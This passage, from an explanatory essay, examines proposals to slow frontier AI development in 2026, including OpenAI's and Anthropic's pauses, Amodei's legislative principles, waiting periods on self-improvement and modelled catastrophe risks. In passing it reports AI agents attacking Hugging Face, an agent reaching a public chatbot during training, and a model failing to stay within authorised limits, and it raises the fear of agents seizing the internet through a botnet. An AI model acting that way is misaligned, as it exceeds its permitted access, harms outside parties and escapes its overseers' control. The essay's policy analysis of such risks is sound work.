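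AI research is harder to halt than the biology research paused in 1974 and 2014 because profits give companies a stronger incentive to cheat than most biologists had. No company was selling products made with recombinant DNA in 1974, and the virus projects of 2014 depended on grants. A scientist who obeyed risked a rival publishing first. An AI company that stops may lose its customers and the investors who paid for its data centres, and its government may expect to lose a military advantage. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan assumes that a company with a year's head start has two and a half times a rival's chance of winning the market.

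The number of organisations that would have to comply with a halt depends on what it covers. Only a few companies train frontier models, probably fewer than the laboratories that could have broken the 1974 request. But many others are less than a year behind, and thousands of people could work on better training methods. Each year that methods improve, more organisations would be able to build what only the leaders can build today.

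The biologists also asked for much less. They gave up a few kinds of experiment for months or a few years, while the proposals for AI would stop the main activity of an industry, in some cases for decades. Berg's colleagues could lift most of their restrictions because they had a practical way to test whether bacteria with foreign DNA were dangerous. Nobody yet has a comparable test for superintelligence, so a halt meant to last until one exists could continue indefinitely.

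## Slowing development without stopping it

In 2026 two leading American developers held back some of their work, although no law required it. OpenAI paused parts of its training twice and shelved a planned release, and Anthropic postponed training its next model. Both continued to develop and sell AI. Their leaders now want the whole industry to accept limits of some kind.

### What stopped and what continued

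OpenAI's first pause came after its agents attacked Hugging Face. On 18 August the company announced that it had suspended part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Six days later it began releasing GPT-6 Astra.

In September, OpenAI went further and stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, at a "real competitive cost", according to Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) links the decision to several security incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. The same month, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably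 stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the main aims were to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that Amodei denied any incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* reports that it had released two, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, earlier in November.

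| Step | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Hugging Face attack | Some reinforcement learning | Preparations to release Astra | OpenAI, as far as is publicly known |
| OpenAI, September | Several security incidents | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Sales of existing models | OpenAI, as far as is publicly known |
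| OpenAI, shelved release | Poor results in internal tests | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales of GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, as far as is publicly known |
| Anthropic, November | No incident, according to Amodei | Pretraining of its next model | Smaller research projects and sales | METR, in principle |

In October, Anthropic agreed to let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assess the company's models and safety practices. METR had also investigated the Hugging Face attack by OpenAI's agents in July, but knowing what the agents did does not show which training runs OpenAI stopped afterwards.

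### Why Amodei would slow down but not stop

In his September essay, Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down now. The first is that AI has been speeding up the development of its successors since about the summer. The second is his fear that within 6 to 12 months, agents that behave as badly as those that attacked Hugging Face, but are more capable, could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

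He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time could not deceive people or act independently in any serious way. Studying them to learn about today's dangers would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Researchers can learn much more from current models about what can go wrong, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

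Under Amodei's plan, companies would first admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with much the same access as employees. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Third, the governments of those countries would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei wants government support because competition law, which generally forbids rivals to limit their output together, could obstruct the agreement between companies. Altman said in September that companies could start improving safety without an exemption or a new law, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

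In November Amodei gave three reasons against stopping development altogether: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if he no longer believed this.

The argument about authoritarian states counts against a halt by America alone, or one that nobody can verify, but not against a halt that China also observed. The benefits of AI are a reason to keep a halt short, but a short halt would only delay them. Amodei's confidence that AI can be built safely therefore matters most, and it has the least support. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, complains that Amodei explains neither why he believes this nor how he would discover that he was wrong. Mowshowitz also wants him to say whether he would favour a pause that every relevant country and company joined,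 since his objection is not really about China if he would still oppose one.

### Five principles for a law

Amodei's proposed legislation would cover five things:

1. **Risk assessment.** Besides assessing the risks of training, internal use and release, companies would report serious incidents publicly.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. The regulator could block a model that was too dangerous.
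3. **Embedded evaluators.** The law would make companies admit them, as some banks admit supervisors.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A markedly more capable model could not help to improve future models for about 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend the wait.
5. **Pacing.** Companies could not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability until their safety measures had improved to match.

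UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei considered limiting the computing power companies use for capabilities research, but prefers thresholds set by an agency. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas. Companies that complied would still be liable for harm caused by their carelessness.

A law that forbids training above a threshold until safety research catches up is close to a conditional moratorium. If the agency set the threshold just above today's models and safety research then made no progress, development of more capable models would stop. A much higher threshold would have no effect for years. Whether Amodei accepts the word "pause" should therefore matter less to supporters of a halt than who sets the thresholds and what evidence companies must provide to exceed them.

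### What a waiting period delays

If a company finished training a model on 1 March, the model could start helping with capabilities research on 15 March under the 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying. If a legal wait also ran from the end of training, that date would be between 30 April and 30 May. Human researchers and the previous model could keep improving AI in the meantime. Anthropic's rule exempts safety work, and Amodei would allow narrow exemptions for it in the law too.

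The company loses only the extra speed the new model would have provided. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, so suppose the previous model makes research twice as fast as people working alone. The resulting delay depends on how much faster the new model would make it:

| Research speed with the new model, compared with people alone | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
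|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 times | 1 day | 5 days | 8 days |
| 3 times | 5 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 10 times | 11 days | 48 days | 72 days |

The wait therefore has little effect while self-improvement is slow and more as it speeds up. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. If each model had to wait before helping to build the next, a 90-day rule would allow at most about four generations a year, and a 14-day rule 26.

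A company could weaken the rule by releasing many small updates, none of which counted as markedly more capable. To prevent this, a regulator would need to compare each version with the last model that went through a waiting period, not just the one before it.

### Six weeks against the lead

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) cites Amodei's view that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart or 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic led its nearest American rival by three months, a full six-week delay would use up almost half of that lead and between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

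The real loss is probably smaller, because Anthropic's smaller research projects continued and will make up some of the lost time. Pretraining also now accounts for a smaller share of progress than it once did.

The benefit to safety is harder to estimate. At the rate of learning Gan assumes, an extra month of safety research at the usual level of effort removes 8.3% of all later danger. Six weeks would remove about 11%, or about 6% if the research were half as productive. That reduction is worth having, but it applies only to one company's models.

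### Promises without a law

Hours after Amodei's November essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published their own statement. They want limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. The limits could rise as safety improves and human abilities grow. They argue that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if people could not understand it. Before crossing each threshold, companies would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient, starting with whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

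To set the thresholds, OpenAI favours using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives scores on a logarithmic scale of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a later model that began to solve open mathematical problems. OpenAI expects further major advances between 0.70 and 0.68. If so, a common limit would have to be set soon to make any difference.

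Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not measure the gains from letting a model reason for longer. OpenAI calculated its figures on its own private code, so outsiders cannot check them.

Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would verify it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The proposal is less developed than Amodei's plan, which at least gives a regulator the power to say no.

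The July letter from AI company employees, *Pacing the Frontier*, is even vaguer about speed. Dean Ball, who signed it, says most of the signatories he knows want a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's (thezvi, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*). They would be trying to prevent a sudden acceleration, whereas many voters would expect a "slowdown" to make AI advance more slowly than it does now.

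In September President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee on safety, but it is voluntary. Amodei welcomed it but warned that the public could be in danger if even one company abandoned its commitments (InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026)).

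### When slowing down reduces the danger

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks what a regulator can promise without knowing how much safety research reduces the danger. The regulator wants to keep the risk of catastrophe below a monthly ceiling and to avoid delaying any advance by more than 12 months, in case a rival takes the lead. As in Gan's other papers, development at full speed takes 18 months and carries an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe.

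The ceiling is about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. If every chip were devoted to safety and research were as productive as assumed, each halving would take 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total. The companies have 30 months, made up of the original 18 and the permitted delay of 12. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no rule can keep the danger under the ceiling without exceeding the permitted delay.

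Gan also describes a plan that works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. The company does only safety research for a year, then develops AI at the originally planned speed. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so capabilities research needs an eighth of the chips instead of half, and safety research gets the rest. At 69% productivity, the plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years' services and get nothing for the first two and a half years.

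Slowing down can also make things worse, because every month with a dangerous model in use adds risk. Delay helps only if researchers learn enough in that time to outweigh the added risk. In the main scenario, an extra month for ordinary safety research helps most at the start. After about month 16 it does harm, because by then the current model is already dangerous and there is little development left to make safer with what researchers learn.

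Amodei's waiting period resembles a rule Gan tests that makes capabilities researchers use an older model. With a 21-month lag and safety research that achieves nothing, that rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 16.8 percentage points. Across ten versions of the scenario in which safety research works in different ways, its effect ranges from a 12-point rise to a 36-point fall. A wait of two or three months would have a much smaller effect either way. An early pause that gives the freed chips to safety researchers lowers the risk in all ten versions, by between 21 and 68 points. A legislature that adopts a waiting period should therefore also require companies to put more computing power into safety.

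The model gives only limited support to Amodei's view that a pause is more useful now than it was in 2023. Starting later is clearly better only if newer AI models make safety research much more productive and older knowledge goes out of date. If productivity triples during development and half of the early knowledge is lost, the best time to start a year's pause is month 9. The chance of catastrophe is then 27%, compared with 30% if the pause starts immediately.

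Monthly ceilings on risk also let the total risk build up over time. If the three companies stayed exactly at Gan's ceiling for 30 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be 77%. A limit on total risk would be safer, though regulators cannot yet measure monthly or total risk. The model also assumes that companies obey the rules.

### Who gains from the rules

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to achieve "regulatory capture", in which a company shapes regulation to suit itself. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, makes a similar complaint about Amodei's November essay. He argues that large companies with many lawyers would write the rules and shut out newcomers, and that nobody would check the officials who could block a model.

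The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that companies usually capture regulation slowly and in private, whereas people are arguing about AI in public and many of them distrust the industry. Amodei also opposes weakening liability and wants states to be free to set stricter rules, which would be odd proposals for a company seeking protection. However, after a draft bill that Anthropic had promoted leaked in October, one of the company's lobbyists promised to revise the bill's provisions on overriding state laws.

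The charge of regulatory capture is less convincing against a waiting period, which mainly restricts companies that already have frontier models, than against Amodei's call for stricter action against distillation. Such action would protect Anthropic from cheaper competitors whether or not it made anyone safer, so it needs separate evidence of a safety benefit. Legislators could reduce the risk of capture by exempting small models, publishing the reasons for each decision to block a model, and letting companies appeal to a court.

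Critics who say companies should not set their own limits have a stronger case, and Amodei largely agrees with them. Anthropic chose the length of its 14-day wait, and it will decide whether its progress is good enough to resume training in January. It has also had shareholders to satisfy since it went public in November. Mowshowitz doubts that audits will be very effective even if the law requires them, because a determined company could write a risk report that satisfies the rules but reveals little. He also says embedded evaluators have not received all the access they were promised, partly because companies want to protect their intellectual property.

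Voluntary limits can still be useful while legislators prepare a law. The AI Futures Project claims that the US government could require pacing today with almost no preparation. A reader objected that no existing law gives anyone that power. If Congress has to pass such a law, voluntary limits may be the only limits for some time, but they are a poor reason for Congress to delay.

Some critics think even a legal limit on the pace of AI development would be too weak. Greg Casar, who with Bernie Sanders introduced the bill to ban superintelligence, responded to Amodei's essay by again calling for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control" (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026)). The waiting period would not satisfy someone who thinks nobody can make superintelligence safe, because it would only delay superintelligence by a few months.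 The threshold rule could, but only if officials were prepared to keep refusing permission.

### Whether a slowdown helps China

President Trump cites the danger of China catching up as a reason for lighter regulation. In response, Amodei proposes slowing China as well, by stopping shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment, cutting off Chinese access to foreign data centres, and protecting model weights from theft. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that he wants Congress to pass three bills to strengthen controls on chips and equipment.

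If new models made research three times as fast as people alone, as in the middle row of the waiting-period table, and each American company produced two generations a year, the legal wait would delay each company by 40 to 60 days a year. A six-month American lead would then last three to four and a half years if Chinese companies kept up their previous speed. The race objection to a waiting period is therefore weak while self-improvement is moderate. It becomes much stronger if a new model can multiply research speed by ten, because a Chinese company with such a model could overtake its American rivals within months. An uncontrolled race would also be most dangerous at that stage, so a waiting period needs an agreement with China before then.

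### How to recognise a real slowdown

A company can announce a pause that changes very little. An outsider would need different evidence for each kind of claim:

| What a company claims | What would confirm it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| It delayed a training run | A start date announced in advance, and chip records | It was not ready to start anyway |
| It moved resources to safety | Shares of staff and computing power, checked by outsiders | It relabelled capabilities research |
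| New models are not yet helping to build the next | Logs showing which models its researchers used | It did not count small updates as new models |
| Its AI is advancing more slowly | The same private tests on every model, including internal ones | The tests missed gains from longer reasoning |

The speed the company is slowing down from also matters. If AI has doubled the speed of a company's research, the company could stop all capabilities work for six weeks of the year and still do as much in the remaining 46 weeks as it used to do in 92. It would progress more slowly than it could have, but much faster than the year before.

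Evaluators can confirm these claims only if they can see internal models and records and publish what they find without the company's approval. Anthropic's delay will soon test this, because Amodei has promised to extend it if security and alignment are not good enough by January. By publishing its own assessment of both before training begins, METR could show whether he kept that promise.
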